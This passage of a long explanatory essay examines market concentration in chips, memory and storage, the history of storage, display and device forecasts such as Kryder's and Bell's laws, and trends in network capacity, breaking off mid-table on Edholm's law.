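Most of these competing chips come from the same factories. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies its rivals. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives TSMC 75 per cent of revenue from contract chipmaking, which means making chips that other companies designed. Its share was 66 per cent two years earlier. Samsung is second with 6 per cent. These figures cover old and new kinds of chip and exclude the processors Intel makes for itself.

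The number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by 2014–2016, and to three when GlobalFoundries withdrew in 2018. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that if costs and sales kept growing at the same rates, the market would support only one manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032, but they expected manufacturers to slow down before that happened. So far three remain. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought out chips of the newest generation, known as 2-nanometre, in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, whose advantage is more in sales than in being first.

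All three depend on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only seller of lithography machines using extreme ultraviolet light. Lithography prints the circuit pattern on the silicon, and extreme ultraviolet light produces the finest patterns. Nikon and Canon sell lithography machines for less advanced work.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts SK hynix at 50 per cent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33 and Micron at 18 (rounded figures). SK hynix had 58 per cent three months earlier. Samsung may have passed it by the next quarter, according to a Bernstein estimate from export statistics, reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026). The leader can change quickly, but the market has only three significant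 suppliers.

| Stage of production, 2026 | Largest supplier | Share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design (computing power shipped) | Nvidia | 62.5% | about 4,600 |
| Contract chipmaking (revenue) | TSMC | 75% | about 5,700 |
| High-bandwidth memory (revenue) | SK hynix | 50% | about 3,900 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |

Every stage far exceeds the American threshold of 1,800 for high concentration. A new chip design can therefore increase the variety of technology while making its designers more dependent on the same few manufacturers.

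This shared manufacturing also weakens part of Thompson and Spanuth's argument. They expected that specialised chips would often use older, cheaper processes and so contribute little to the cost of new ones. Many of the experts they interviewed doubted that going beyond the 7-nanometre generation would be profitable. But AI developers wanted the newest processes and could pay for them. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that GPUs and custom AI chips were filling TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre production lines, and that 2-nanometre chips had brought in their first revenue.

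The old cycle of chip sales funding better manufacturing continues, because sales of specialised chips now help to pay for processes that general-purpose processors can also use. This should help general-purpose processors improve faster, but it won't necessarily make them cheaper, because their users must compete with AI companies for the same production capacity. TrendForce reports rising prices for advanced manufacturing and widespread memory shortages.

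### Is the AI chip the new general-purpose processor?

AI chips are not general-purpose in the technical sense, because none can run every kind of program. Operating systems and most databases still need a central processor. TrendForce found that in early 2026 the growing use of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, also raised demand for central processors.

In the economic sense, Nvidia's GPU comes close to being general-purpose. It began in video games and spread to scientific simulation, oil exploration and AI, and its sales now pay for a new design almost every year. People also adapt their methods to it, as with AlexNet, a neural network that was trained on GPUs and won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Neural networks have widened the GPU's uses further, because they use much the same arithmetic to translate a letter, recognise a face or write a program.

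Chip makers have also combined different kinds of processor. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* describes how Nvidia added circuits for deep learning to GPUs that still ran scientific simulations, while makers of central processors added circuits for graphics and encryption. The number of specialised circuits can therefore grow faster than the number of separate chips.

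If the GPU is the new standard, rivals face the problem that specialised chips once had with Intel's processors. Nvidia keeps improving its GPUs, so a start-up can lose its lead while still looking for customers. Google and Amazon can more easily earn back what they invest in chips, because their own data centres provide a large first market. This may be why they have substantial shares, unlike most of the start-ups.

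Software has helped protect Nvidia from competitors, because developers wrote so much of their code for its CUDA programming system, but that protection may be weakening. An AI developer quoted in the J.P. Morgan report said that getting models to run on AMD's chips used to take six to twelve months and now takes three days, because newer AI models do the engineering, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. This is one customer's experience, but if it becomes common, AI developers will have less need for a single standard chip. Anthropic already trains and runs its Claude models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, choosing among them by task.

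## Will data storage keep several technologies side by side?

Data storage has never had one universal technology comparable to the general-purpose processor. Three media hold most of the world's digital data. Flash memory, used in phones, laptops and solid-state drives (SSDs), stores data as electric charge in cells on a chip. Hard disks store it as magnetic marks on spinning platters, and tape stores it as magnetic marks on a ribbon inside a cartridge. Tape and disk date from the 1950s and flash from the 1980s.

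### What each medium does best

In a presentation at the Library of Congress, Lauhoff (2026), of IBM, estimated that a terabyte of storage in 2025 cost about 66 dollars on flash, 15 on disk and 2 on tape. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, enough for about 200 films. The tape figure covers the cartridge but not the drive, and assumes that the data will compress. A terabyte of video, which hardly compresses further, costs about 5 dollars on tape.

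| Medium | Price per terabyte, 2025 | Largest capacity, 2026 | Typical wait for one file | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | $66 | over 120 TB per drive | 0.1 milliseconds | Cells wear out and lose charge |
| Hard disk | $15 | 44 TB per drive | 10 milliseconds | Moving parts fail |
| Tape | $2 (compressed) | 50 TB per cartridge (uncompressed) | about a minute | The drive must wind to the right place |

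Once a tape is in position, it delivers data faster than an ordinary disk, because the drive reads 32 tracks at once. Tape therefore suits large files that people rarely need.

Flash cells often survive only a few thousand erasures, and an SSD left without power for years may lose its contents. Disks tolerate far more rewriting, but their owners usually replace them after about five years. A tape can last about thirty years on a shelf, where it uses no power and hackers can't reach it. Large organisations often use all three, with flash for data in constant use, disks for the bulk and tape for archives.

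At recent prices, flash would save too little to justify using it for archives too, though some engineers argue for the switch because idle chips need little power and rarely fail. A 30-terabyte disk drive that draws 8 watts uses less than 25 cents' worth of electricity per terabyte each year, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Flash cost about 51 dollars more per terabyte than disk to buy in 2025.

### Kryder's law and the disks of 2020

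In 2005 *Scientific American* named a law after Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. He had observed that the density of data on disks was growing faster than the number of transistors on a chip. People usually state Kryder's law as density growing by about 40 per cent a year.

*After Hard Drives* (Kryder and Kim, 2009) used that rate to compare the disks of 2020 with 13 possible successors. It projected that a laptop drive with two 2.5-inch platters would hold about 40 terabytes and cost about 40 dollars. A Phys.org article on the study, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gives the same price but a capacity of "more than 14 TB". A 500-gigabyte drive would reach the lower figure after ten years of 40 per cent annual growth, but would need nearly 50 per cent a year to reach 40 terabytes by 2020.

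The projection failed on either figure. In 2020 a two-platter laptop drive held 2 terabytes and cost roughly 60 dollars, or about 30 dollars a terabyte instead of the projected one to three. The largest drives on general sale held 18 terabytes, on nine of the bigger 3.5-inch platters. Seagate's largest drive of 2026 holds 44 terabytes on ten 3.5-inch platters, or 4.4 terabytes per platter, while Kryder and Kim expected 20 from a platter with about half the area.

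The failure was obvious well before 2020. The Register (2014) reported that laptop platters still held only about 500 gigabytes. Capacity would have had to grow fortyfold in the next six years, or about 85 per cent a year.

A modest error in the growth rate can produce a miss of this size. Growth of 40 per cent a year multiplies density by about 29 in ten years, while growth of 15 per cent multiplies it by about 4. After two years, however, density is only about 1.5 times as high at the faster rate as at the slower one, so a forecaster could easily mistake the shortfall for a temporary setback. Disk makers could also blame the 2011 floods in Thailand, which closed several of their factories. But the slowdown had begun in 2010, and by 2014 disk storage cost more than seven times what the earlier trend implied. Lauhoff puts recent density growth at about 11 per cent a year, which is less than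 threefold in a decade.

The slowdown matters most to people who keep data indefinitely. Suppose an archive replaces its disks every five years and the price per terabyte falls as fast as density rises. If density grows by a factor g each year, the cost of all the disks the archive will ever buy is 1/(1 − 1/g⁵) times the cost of the first set. That is 1.2 times at 40 per cent growth, 2 times at 15 per cent and 2.5 times at 11 per cent. If prices stop falling, the total has no limit. According to the blog post *Flat Prices for Storage*, consumer disks cost about the same per terabyte as they did ten years earlier, though Lauhoff's figures show a long-term decline for the market as a whole.

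Kryder and Kim did better at ranking the technologies. They correctly expected disks to remain cheaper than every rival in 2020. They thought one of the two most promising successors was phase-change memory, which stores data by switching a glassy material between two states. Intel began selling a memory widely believed to be of this type in 2017 but abandoned it in 2022.

They also wrongly expected flash to reach its technical limits before 2020. They based this on how far manufacturers could shrink each cell. Manufacturers instead stacked cells in layers and stored several bits in each. These methods have kept flash density growing by about 30 per cent a year since about 2010, according to *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* by David Rosenthal, who has written about digital preservation for many years. Rosenthal adds that both methods have limits too.

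### The long wait for heat-assisted recording

Growth in disk density slowed because denser disks need smaller magnetic grains, which are hard to make both stable and writable. In very small grains, ordinary warmth can reverse the magnetism and destroy the data. A material whose magnetism is harder to reverse prevents this, but the recording head is then too weak to write on it. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) adds a laser that heats a tiny spot to more than 400 °C for about a nanosecond. The head can write to that spot while it is hot, and the data become stable as it cools.

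Seagate began research on HAMR in the late 1990s. In 2013 it expected to sell the first drives in 2014, and its rival Western Digital expected to follow in 2016. The next promised date was 2018, according to AnandTech's *Hard disk drives with HAMR technology set to arrive in 2018*. By 2019, Rosenthal noted on his blog, Seagate was promising drives of at least 20 terabytes in 2020.

Seagate supplied 20-terabyte drives to selected customers at the end of 2020, but high-volume production took several more years. In March 2026, Seagate (2026) announced that it was shipping 44-terabyte HAMR drives in volume to two large cloud companies. The technology works, but it reached large-scale use about a decade after the date in the 2013 roadmap.

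Western Digital has postponed the switch to heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR). Tom's Hardware's *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers* reports that Western Digital's 40-terabyte drive, due in the second half of 2026, does not use HAMR. The drive overlaps its tracks like roof tiles, which saves space but makes overwriting slow.

Seagate plans 50-terabyte drives for late 2027 and eventually 100-terabyte ones, according to TechSpot's *Seagate aims to launch 50TB HAMR hard drives in 2027*. Toshiba, the third disk maker, is aiming for about 65 terabytes around 2030. Going from 44 to 65 terabytes in four years would take growth of about 10 per cent a year, which is too slow for a return to Kryder's law. Rosenthal thinks Seagate's recent work could speed up density growth significantly, but HAMR's history is a good reason to wait until the drives ship before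 counting on that.

### Has flash replaced the disk?

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions about flash and disk. The 2005 *Scientific American* article predicted that small hard disks would replace flash in phones, cameras and cars. That same year, Apple replaced the iPod mini, which contained a tiny disk, with the flash-based iPod nano, and flash later took nearly the whole market for storage in portable devices.

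Around 2012, Villazon predicted in *Future shock* that hard disks would be "long gone" from home computers within ten years. He was largely right about new laptops. But he expected flash and cloud storage together to replace the disk, and cloud companies keep much of their data on hard disks. By 2026, about 90 per cent of the capacity Seagate shipped went to data centres. Across the industry, disk's share of all storage capacity shipped fell steeply after 2008 but rose again in 2024.

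Aaron Rakers, an analyst at Wells Fargo, made a more testable forecast in 2019 that businesses would start to prefer SSDs once flash cost no more than five times as much as disk. The ratio was nearly ten in 2009. It was 4.4 in 2025 by Lauhoff's average prices, apparently below the threshold, but those averages cover everything from memory cards to data-centre drives. The ratio for comparable 30-terabyte data-centre drives was still about seven that summer.

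A year later the price ratio was 18.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*. Buyers have therefore not yet had a clear chance to prove Rakers right or wrong. Lauhoff and his co-author, Sassan Shahidi, expect no viable alternative to flash, disk and tape within ten years.

### Few makers and a shortage

More than 200 companies have made hard disks, but only Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba still make them on a large scale. Toshiba took over Fujitsu's disk business in 2009, Seagate bought Samsung's in 2011, and Western Digital bought Hitachi's in 2012. Toshiba now supplies just over 10 per cent of disk capacity, according to TechRadar's *Hard drives were supposed to lose the storage war*. Even if the other two share the rest equally, the concentration index is about 4,100. Some parts come from even fewer firms. The Japanese company Nitto Denko has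 more than 90 per cent of the market for one component that supports the magnetic heads.

Tape is even more concentrated. IBM is the only manufacturer of drives for LTO, the main tape format, and only Fujifilm and Sony make the cartridges. Flash has about six large makers. Their number rose in February 2025, when Western Digital made its flash business a separate company, Sandisk, as its *Form 8-K* (2026) records. But Sandisk shares factories with the Japanese maker Kioxia, so the split did not add any factories.

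AI data centres need all these products, and demand has exceeded supply. Contract prices for flash chips roughly tripled over the first three quarters of 2026. Tom's Hardware cites an index from VDURA, which sells systems combining flash and disk. In that index, the price of a 30-terabyte SSD rose from 3,460 to 22,600 dollars in a year, and that of a disk of the same size from 495 to 1,216. VDURA has already revised its past figures once. If the SSD prices are right, the rise cancelled about seven years of improvement at 30 per cent a year, even though flash technology did not get worse.

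Large customers on long contracts have paid much less for disks than VDURA's price of about 41 dollars per terabyte. The revenue and shipments in Asianet Newsable's *STX Stock Rallies As Much As 9% After-Hours On Q4 Beat* imply that Seagate received about 17 dollars per terabyte between April and June 2026, up from 15 a year earlier. The figures in Wallstreetcn's *希捷电话会* (2026) imply that it received about 19 in the next quarter.

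Smaller buyers have fared worse. TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026) reports that disk makers were serving data centres first, which left ordinary drives scarce and pushed contract prices up for five quarters in a row. Shanklin's *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (2026) found that by September the price of a 4-terabyte consumer disk had risen from about 120 dollars to 240.

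The shortage also affects DRAM, the working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that some memory chips cost ten times as much as a year earlier, and that SK hynix has sold all the DRAM it can make through 2029. Motorola halved the storage in one of its phones and still raised the price. New factories should ease the shortage somewhat, starting in 2028.

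Whether the disk shortage eases depends on three companies. Toshiba plans almost to double its output of data-centre drives by fiscal 2027. Seagate has committed most of its data-centre capacity through 2028. It plans to put more data on each drive rather than build more drives, and to keep investment at 4 to 6 per cent of revenue. The shortage has been very profitable for the existing makers. Western Digital's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 41 to 54 per cent in a year.

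### Glass, DNA and other archival media

Any new archival medium has a small market, so it faces the same difficulty as a specialised chip with few users. LTO tape accounts for less than 1 per cent of spending on storage media and less than 5 per cent of capacity. The makers of a 1-terabyte optical disc for archives cancelled it in 2023 because too few customers wanted it.

Glass has the best laboratory results on durability. In 2026 Microsoft researchers described a system that uses very short laser pulses to write data inside a piece of glass 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. The glass holds 4.8 terabytes, and ageing tests suggest that the data could last more than 10,000 years. But a single laser beam writes only 25.6 million bits a second and would need about 17 days to fill the glass, while a modern tape drive writes the same amount in under four hours. Several beams can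 work in parallel. Microsoft has not put the system on sale, so there is no market price to compare with tape.

DNA can hold far more data in a given volume than any of these media, and it can last for thousands of years if it stays cool and dry, but it is difficult to make. In 2019 researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington built a machine that took 21 hours to write the word "hello" in DNA and read it back without human help. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski paid about $7,000 to write 2 megabytes, or more than $3 billion per terabyte. Writing DNA has become cheaper since then, but even a thousandfold reduction would leave the price above $3 million per terabyte.

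## Have displays and personal devices multiplied or merged?

People choose a storage medium mainly for its price, speed and durability. A personal device also has to fit a pocket, a lap or a wrist and have a screen large enough to read. Forecasters who focused on chips and memory tended to expect the phone to absorb the other devices. Their opponents expected computing to spread into dozens of objects or disappear into the surroundings.

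### One device or twenty

In *Mobile Phones Will Become the Primary Personal Computing Devices*, Barton, Zhai and Cousins (2005) of IBM argued that the PC would fade into a role like the mainframe's. Their argument depended on storage. Portable music players already held 80 gigabytes, and the three expected a terabyte in a portable device at consumer prices within ten years. A phone with that much storage could hold all its owner's files and use a separate screen and keyboard at home or at work.

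Barton and his colleagues expected the phone to become the main computer for billions of people, many of whom had never had a PC, but they granted that PCs would remain better for complex spreadsheets and 3D games. An essay from about 2010 in Communications of the ACM overstated their paper's claim, summarising it as a prediction that most people would soon have only a phone.

John Herlihy, who ran Google's European business, went further in March 2010, telling a conference in Dublin that desktops would be irrelevant in three years, according to Silicon Republic's *In three years desktops will be irrelevant* (2010). In 2013 manufacturers still shipped more than 300 million PCs, well over 100 million of them desktops. He was closer to the truth in expecting phones to become the main screen for finding information, since by late 2016 people were opening more web pages on phones and tablets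 than on PCs.

The hardware in the IBM forecast did arrive. Phones with a terabyte of storage went on sale in 2019, about four years late. Motorola sold a phone that plugged into a laptop-shaped dock in 2011, and since 2017 many Samsung phones have been able to run a desktop-style screen on a monitor. Few people work this way, probably because it saves little money. A cheap laptop costs little more than a portable screen and keyboard, and it works without the phone.

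On the other side, Jay McBain of the PC maker Lenovo recalled in Channel Futures (2010) that he had written about owning 20 computers within five years, one of them a "Smart-Jacket". Mark Rolston of Frog Design predicted in MIT Technology Review's *Today's Phones and Tablets Will Die Out Like the PC* (2013) that an invisible network of chips and sensors in clothing, accessories and buildings would replace phones and tablets. His example of a watch that pays with a tap became real within two years, but the phone did not die out.

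Two other forecasts don't fit clearly on either side. The writer Kevin Kelly expected hundreds of new specialised devices, but in The Technium's *Your Two Things* he predicted that the average person would carry only two. Plugable, a company that sells docking stations, imagined a 2020 with displays everywhere and far fewer computers, often one per house or room.

Personal devices have both merged and multiplied. The phone absorbed the music player, the satellite navigator and most of the camera market. Shipments of digital cameras fell from about 120 million in 2010 to under 10 million in 2024. Over the same years, many people in rich countries added a tablet, a smartwatch and wireless earphones, while many in poorer countries have only a phone. Displays multiplied, as Plugable expected, but so did computers, because nearly every new television has its own processor.

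### Bell's law

Gordon Bell designed minicomputers, the refrigerator-sized machines that undercut mainframes in the 1960s. According to All About Circuits, he first stated Bell's law in 1970. It holds that a new, cheaper class of computer forms about once a decade. A class is a group of computers in one price range, with its own software, network and user interface.

*Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* (Bell, 2008) explains that as chips improve, a manufacturer can make a more powerful computer at the same price, or use a small part of what a chip can hold to make a much cheaper one. By 2007 the most advanced chips had a billion transistors, but a simple processor core needed fewer than 50,000. The rest of a small chip could hold memory, a radio or sensors, which is how a processor came to fit in a camera or a phone.

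Bell predicted that old classes of computer would disappear as well as that new ones would form. A cheaper class sells in larger numbers, improves faster and eventually takes over the work of the class above it, as PCs took over from the engineering workstations of the 1980s. "Generality always wins," he wrote, and he expected phones to become the "single universal device", with a television as the screen for whatever needed a large one. He therefore agreed with the IBM researchers about the number of personal devices.

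The table compares six classes. The figures for headsets and AI glasses come from the research firm Omdia, via Cyprus Mail's *Consumers swap bulky VR headsets for lightweight XR glasses* (2026) and Omdia's own *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026). The other figures are round industry estimates.

| Class | Product that established it | Shipments |
|---|---|---|
| PC | Apple II, 1977 | about 280 million in 2025 |
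| Smartphone | iPhone, 2007 | about 1.25 billion in 2025 |
| Tablet | iPad, 2010 | over 150 million in 2025 |
| Smartwatch | Apple Watch, 2015 | about 150 million in 2025 |
| Virtual-reality headsets and plug-in display glasses | Oculus Rift, 2016 | 1.9 million in the first half of 2026 |
| AI glasses | Ray-Ban Meta, 2023 | 4.2 million in the first half of 2026 |

The timing fits only loosely. Phones, tablets and watches arrived within eight years of each other, and a tablet can be counted as either its own class or a large phone. New classes are also not clearly cheaper than older ones, since a good phone now costs more than a basic laptop.

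The kinds of computer that Bell expected to die out have been slow to do so. PC shipments are about a fifth below their 2011 peak. Shipments of tablets, which many people expected to replace laptops, peaked at around 230 million in 2014. Even the mainframe, which Bell considered displaced by about 1995, still has a niche, and IBM released a new model in 2025.

Bell said that one class of computer can take over another's work if it has enough memory and suitable interfaces, which helps to explain this. Minicomputers and PCs differed mostly in power and price, and better chips removed those differences. Phones and PCs differ in screen and keyboard size, which depends on people's hands and eyes. The essayist in Communications of the ACM doubted at the time that anyone could do serious work on a tiny screen without something like a retinal display. He also expected people to keep finding uses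 for more computing power than a phone could offer. He owned five devices and expected to keep owning several, which proved more accurate than a forecast of one device or twenty.

### Four kinds of display

Displays have stayed varied for similar reasons.

In a liquid-crystal display (LCD), a lamp behind the screen shines through millions of tiny shutters. A voltage turns the liquid crystals in each shutter to control how much light gets through. Even a closed shutter leaks a little light, so black looks slightly grey, but no other technology makes large screens as cheaply.

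In an organic light-emitting diode (OLED) display, each dot is a carbon-based material that glows when current passes through it, so the display needs no lamp. A dot that is off is completely black. OLED screens can be very thin and can bend, which suits phones. But the materials fade with use, and an image that stays on the screen too long can leave a faint permanent trace.

Micro-LED displays also make their own light, but they use tiny crystals like those in LED lamps, which makes them brighter and longer-lasting. They are hard to assemble. A 4K television needs about 25 million crystals, a red, a green and a blue one for each of its roughly 8.3 million pixels. Even if 99.99 per cent of them work, the screen has about 2,500 faulty dots. So far micro-LED has reached only a few expensive products, such as wall-sized televisions and a 2,000-dollar Garmin watch released in 2025.

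Electronic paper moves charged black and white particles up or down inside tiny capsules. It reflects the light in the room, as ordinary paper does, and needs no power to keep an image. It changes too slowly for good video, so its main uses are e-readers and price labels on shop shelves.

In 2024, OLED had slightly more than half of the phone screen market, by number of panels, but only about 3 per cent of the television market. LCD had nearly all the rest of both.

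Display manufacturing is concentrated in a few countries, and the leading country has changed several times. Japanese companies made most LCDs in the early 1990s, then South Korean and Taiwanese companies overtook them, and Chinese companies now make roughly 70 per cent of LCD television panels. If China counted as one supplier, its share alone would put the concentration index at 4,900, but BOE, TCL and other Chinese companies compete with each other. Samsung left the LCD business in 2022, and Sharp closed Japan's last factory for LCD television panels in 2024. South Korea still leads in OLED. Samsung and LG make almost all OLED panels for televisions, but Chinese companies make about half of those for phones. One Taiwanese company, E Ink, supplies nearly all electronic paper.

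### Displays in glasses, on sheets and in three dimensions

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that displays in glasses would be in use in 2009. When critics marked this wrong, he replied that some such systems existed and that he had never said they would be common, according to Long Now's *Is Kurzweil's Future Arriving*. The software engineer Dan Luu, who has graded many futurists and found most of their forecasts wrong, objects that pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999. If a few specialised devices were enough, the prediction was already true when Kurzweil published it.

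Kurzweil's prediction for 2019 left less room for argument. The blog Future and Cosmos quotes his prediction that three-dimensional displays in glasses and contact lenses "are used routinely as primary interfaces" for dealing with other people and with computers. He also expected phone calls to include lifelike three-dimensional images sent directly to the eye. Slashdot lists this among the predictions that volunteer assessors judged false.

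He did better with handheld screens, expecting thin, light, very sharp displays to be the preferred way of reading documents by 2019. Luu marks this wrong as well, partly because many people still preferred paper. That seems harsh, given how much people were reading on phones and tablets by then.

Patrick Dixon, a British futurist, predicted "paper-thin display sheets by 2005" in *Futurewise* (1998). Screens were indeed getting thinner, but LG's television less than 3 millimetres thick, which hangs on a wall like a poster, came out only in 2017, and foldable phones followed in 2019. Dixon also imagined an electronic book with more than a hundred such sheets as pages. Luu points out that an e-reader has no obvious need for more than one. A printed book needs hundreds of pages because its ink is fixed, while a screen can show each new page in the same place, so this forecast would have failed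 even with better technology.

Dixon was right that the bulky cathode-ray tube would disappear. Most buyers replaced it with LCDs, which were already in every laptop when he wrote, rather than the projectors and lasers aimed at the retina that he expected.

3D television worked and was widely sold. After the film *Avatar* appeared in December 2009, all the large manufacturers brought out sets that showed each eye a slightly different picture through special glasses. Tens of millions of households bought one, often because any good new television included the feature. The BBC estimated that only about half of British homes with a 3D set watched the opening of the 2012 Olympics in 3D, and about 5 per cent watched its 3D programmes that Christmas. The BBC suspended 3D broadcasts in 2013, and by 2017 the main manufacturers had stopped making the sets. Fast screens, which many 3D sets needed to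 alternate between the two pictures, remained useful for sport and video games.

### Glasses and headsets in 2025 and 2026

Headsets come closest to what Kurzweil described, and their sales are falling. Omdia's shipment total for the first half of 2026, which includes virtual-reality headsets and display glasses that plug into a phone or computer, was 38.7 per cent lower than a year earlier. Yearly shipments had already fallen in each of the four years after 2021. Glasses rose from 10.2 to 25.8 per cent of the total, so shipments of headsets alone must have fallen by about half, from roughly 2.8 million to 1.4 million.

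George Jijiashvili of Omdia told Cyprus Mail that Meta's Quest 3 and 3S had better specifications at affordable prices but didn't widen the audience much. Headsets are still bulky, and most people other than enthusiasts don't want to wear one.

Glasses with a camera, speakers and an AI assistant are selling well, but 96 per cent of AI glasses have no display, according to Tang (2026) in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*. The models without a display are cheaper and lighter and use more mature technology, according to FutureFive's *Meta dominates AI glasses market as shipments surge 263%* (2026). In this case the display has not improved as Kurzweil expected, so his forecast was wrong about the technology as well as its use.

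If Tang's 4 per cent also holds for Omdia's 4.2 million AI glasses, about 170,000 pairs had a display. Adding the plug-in glasses brings the total to about 660,000 in six months. Manufacturers probably shipped around 600 million phones in the same period, so seven years after Kurzweil's date there was roughly one pair of display glasses for every 900 phones shipped.

Estimates of growth differ widely, from Omdia's 127 per cent to Counterpoint's 263 per cent for the same half-year. For the second quarter alone, IDC counted 3.547 million units of smart eyewear, only 35.3 per cent more than a year earlier, and shipments in China fell for the first time, according to TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026). The firms define the market differently, and the definition can even determine whether it grows or shrinks. IDC's combined total for headsets and smart glasses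 grew by 44.4 per cent in 2025, while shipments of Meta's Quest headsets fell by 42.3 per cent, according to IT-Online's *Smart glasses redefine XR market* (2026).

Bell expected a new class to begin with up to hundreds of competing companies and then shrink to between two and a dozen. AI glasses have begun with one company far ahead. Meta had 81.3 per cent of the market in the first half of 2026 by Omdia's count, and that share alone gives a concentration index of about 6,600. The runner-up, Even Realities, had 2.4 per cent with a model that has a small display but no camera or speakers. In China, Alibaba, INMO and Xiaomi together have less than half of the market, and manufacturers are trying many combinations of camera, display and sound. In headsets and plug-in glasses, Meta's share fell from 71.3 to 48.2 per cent in a year.

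Shipments of AI glasses have grown fast. *Smart Glasses Surge* (Ubrani, 2026) reports that about 2.25 million pairs without displays shipped in the first quarter of 2026, against 2.7 million in all of 2024. IDC expects glasses with displays to outsell headsets by 2027, but they could do so without becoming common. If Omdia's figures for plug-in display glasses and headsets keep changing at their latest rates, the glasses will pass headsets in the first half of 2027, with fewer than 800,000 of each.

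## Have networks grown steadily and in variety?

The capacity of communications networks provides some of the strongest evidence for gradual change. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no jump of more than ten years' progress in any of three long records. One is the total capacity of cables across the Atlantic from 1956 to 2018. The other two multiply the bits a line carries each second by the distance a signal can travel before it needs boosting, because a signal blurs as it travels and a longer stretch of cable must therefore carry fewer bits each second. One of these covers all technologies from 1840 to 2015, and the other covers optical fibre alone from 1975 to 2000.

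### Steady capacity and a sudden first message

Optical fibre, which carries pulses of light through glass, was the most likely source of a jump. The most advanced copper system before it, from 1975, carried 274 megabits (million bits) a second but needed a booster about every kilometre. The first commercial fibre system carried only 45 megabits a second, but over up to 10 kilometres. Multiplying speed by distance gives 450 for fibre and 274 for copper, a gain that would have taken about five years at the earlier growth rate of 11 per cent a year.

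This result depends partly on the choice of curve. If progress before fibre was exponential, fibre was 27 years ahead of the trend in the main historical data, which leave out minor improvements. AI Impacts prefers a curve whose growth rate keeps rising, because it fits the whole record better and leaves no jump above ten years. Since 2023 its page has carried a warning about uncorrected errors, which AI Impacts thinks probably don't affect the conclusion.

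Individual cables show the same acceleration. Gresser (2023), in *PPI's Trade Fact of the Week*, lists capacities of 0.1 bits per second for the Atlantic telegraph of 1858, 280 million for the first Atlantic fibre cable in 1988, and 180 trillion for the 2Africa cable in 2023. (He labels the figures bytes per second, but they match the cables' capacities in bits.) Capacity grew by an average of about 18 per cent a year over the first 130 years and 47 per cent over the next 35.

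The 1858 telegraph cable, though, sped up short transatlantic messages by about 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts the cable that replaced it in 1866 as another jump, of 1,335 years.

Telegraph lines had worked on land for more than a decade, but ships were still the fastest way to send a message across the Atlantic, because a cable that stopped halfway was useless. When a cable finally reached the other shore, electricity replaced steam for the whole journey at once. Ships later remained the fastest way to cross the Atlantic until aeroplanes had enough range to do it.

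The slow cable of 1858 could carry far less than the post, since a single mailbag held many thousands of words. AI Impacts' capacity records leave out letters, and the Atlantic one starts in 1956, when the first telephone cable crossed the ocean, so they don't show when cables overtook ships in capacity. After that, engineers could raise capacity in many small ways, with better cables, better boosters and more colours of light in each fibre. They had much less room to reduce the delay. A signal in fibre travels at about 70 per cent of the speed of light and takes just under 30 milliseconds from New York to London, and even light in empty space would take almost 20.

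### Nielsen's law and Edholm's law

In 1998 the website design expert Jakob Nielsen proposed that a high-end user's connection speed grows by 50 per cent a year. His data began in 1984 with a modem that ran at 300 bits a second. CircleID's *Nielsen’s Law of Internet Bandwidth* (2019) reports that he measured growth of 53 per cent a year up to 1998 and 49 per cent a year over the next decade. Knittle (2016), in *Keeping Pace with Nielsen’s Law*, thought the speed of the fastest packages on sale had grown by closer to 60 per cent a year.

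Growth of 50 per cent a year from the speed of Nielsen's modem gives about 5 gigabits (billion bits) a second in 2025. IP Carrier's *How Cloonan's Curve Suggests Cable Operators Can Extend the Life of HFC* (2021) gives 10 gigabits a second as the law's prediction for that year. By 2025 several American companies were selling home connections of 5 to 10 gigabits a second, and one offered 50, so the law still described what an enthusiast could buy.

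The average American household's internet speed has grown more slowly than Nielsen's law predicts for high-end users. A table in Ooma's *Average U.S. Internet Speeds Over Time*, which combines several sources, shows an increase from 43 megabits a second in 2018 to 214 in 2025, or about 26 per cent a year. At that rate speeds grow tenfold in a decade, compared with 58-fold at Nielsen's rate. According to an industry forecast reported by Telecompetitor, 100 to 300 megabits a second will be adequate for most households until about 2031. If so, the fastest connections will increasingly exceed what most people need.

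Phil Edholm, of the equipment maker Nortel, compared three kinds of connection: mobile phones, "nomadic" connections such as Wi-Fi at home, and wired office networks. His law holds that their speeds grow at similar rates, with the slower ones following the faster ones after a predictable delay. The first three columns of figures below come from *Edholm's Law of Bandwidth* (IEEE Spectrum, 2004). The fourth continues the forecast at tenfold growth every five years, and the last gives rough American speeds.

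| Connection | 1999 | 2004 | Forecast for 2009 | Same growth to 2024 | Typical in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile | 5–10 kb/s | 100 kb/s | 1 Mb/s | 1 Gb/s | 100–200 Mb/s |
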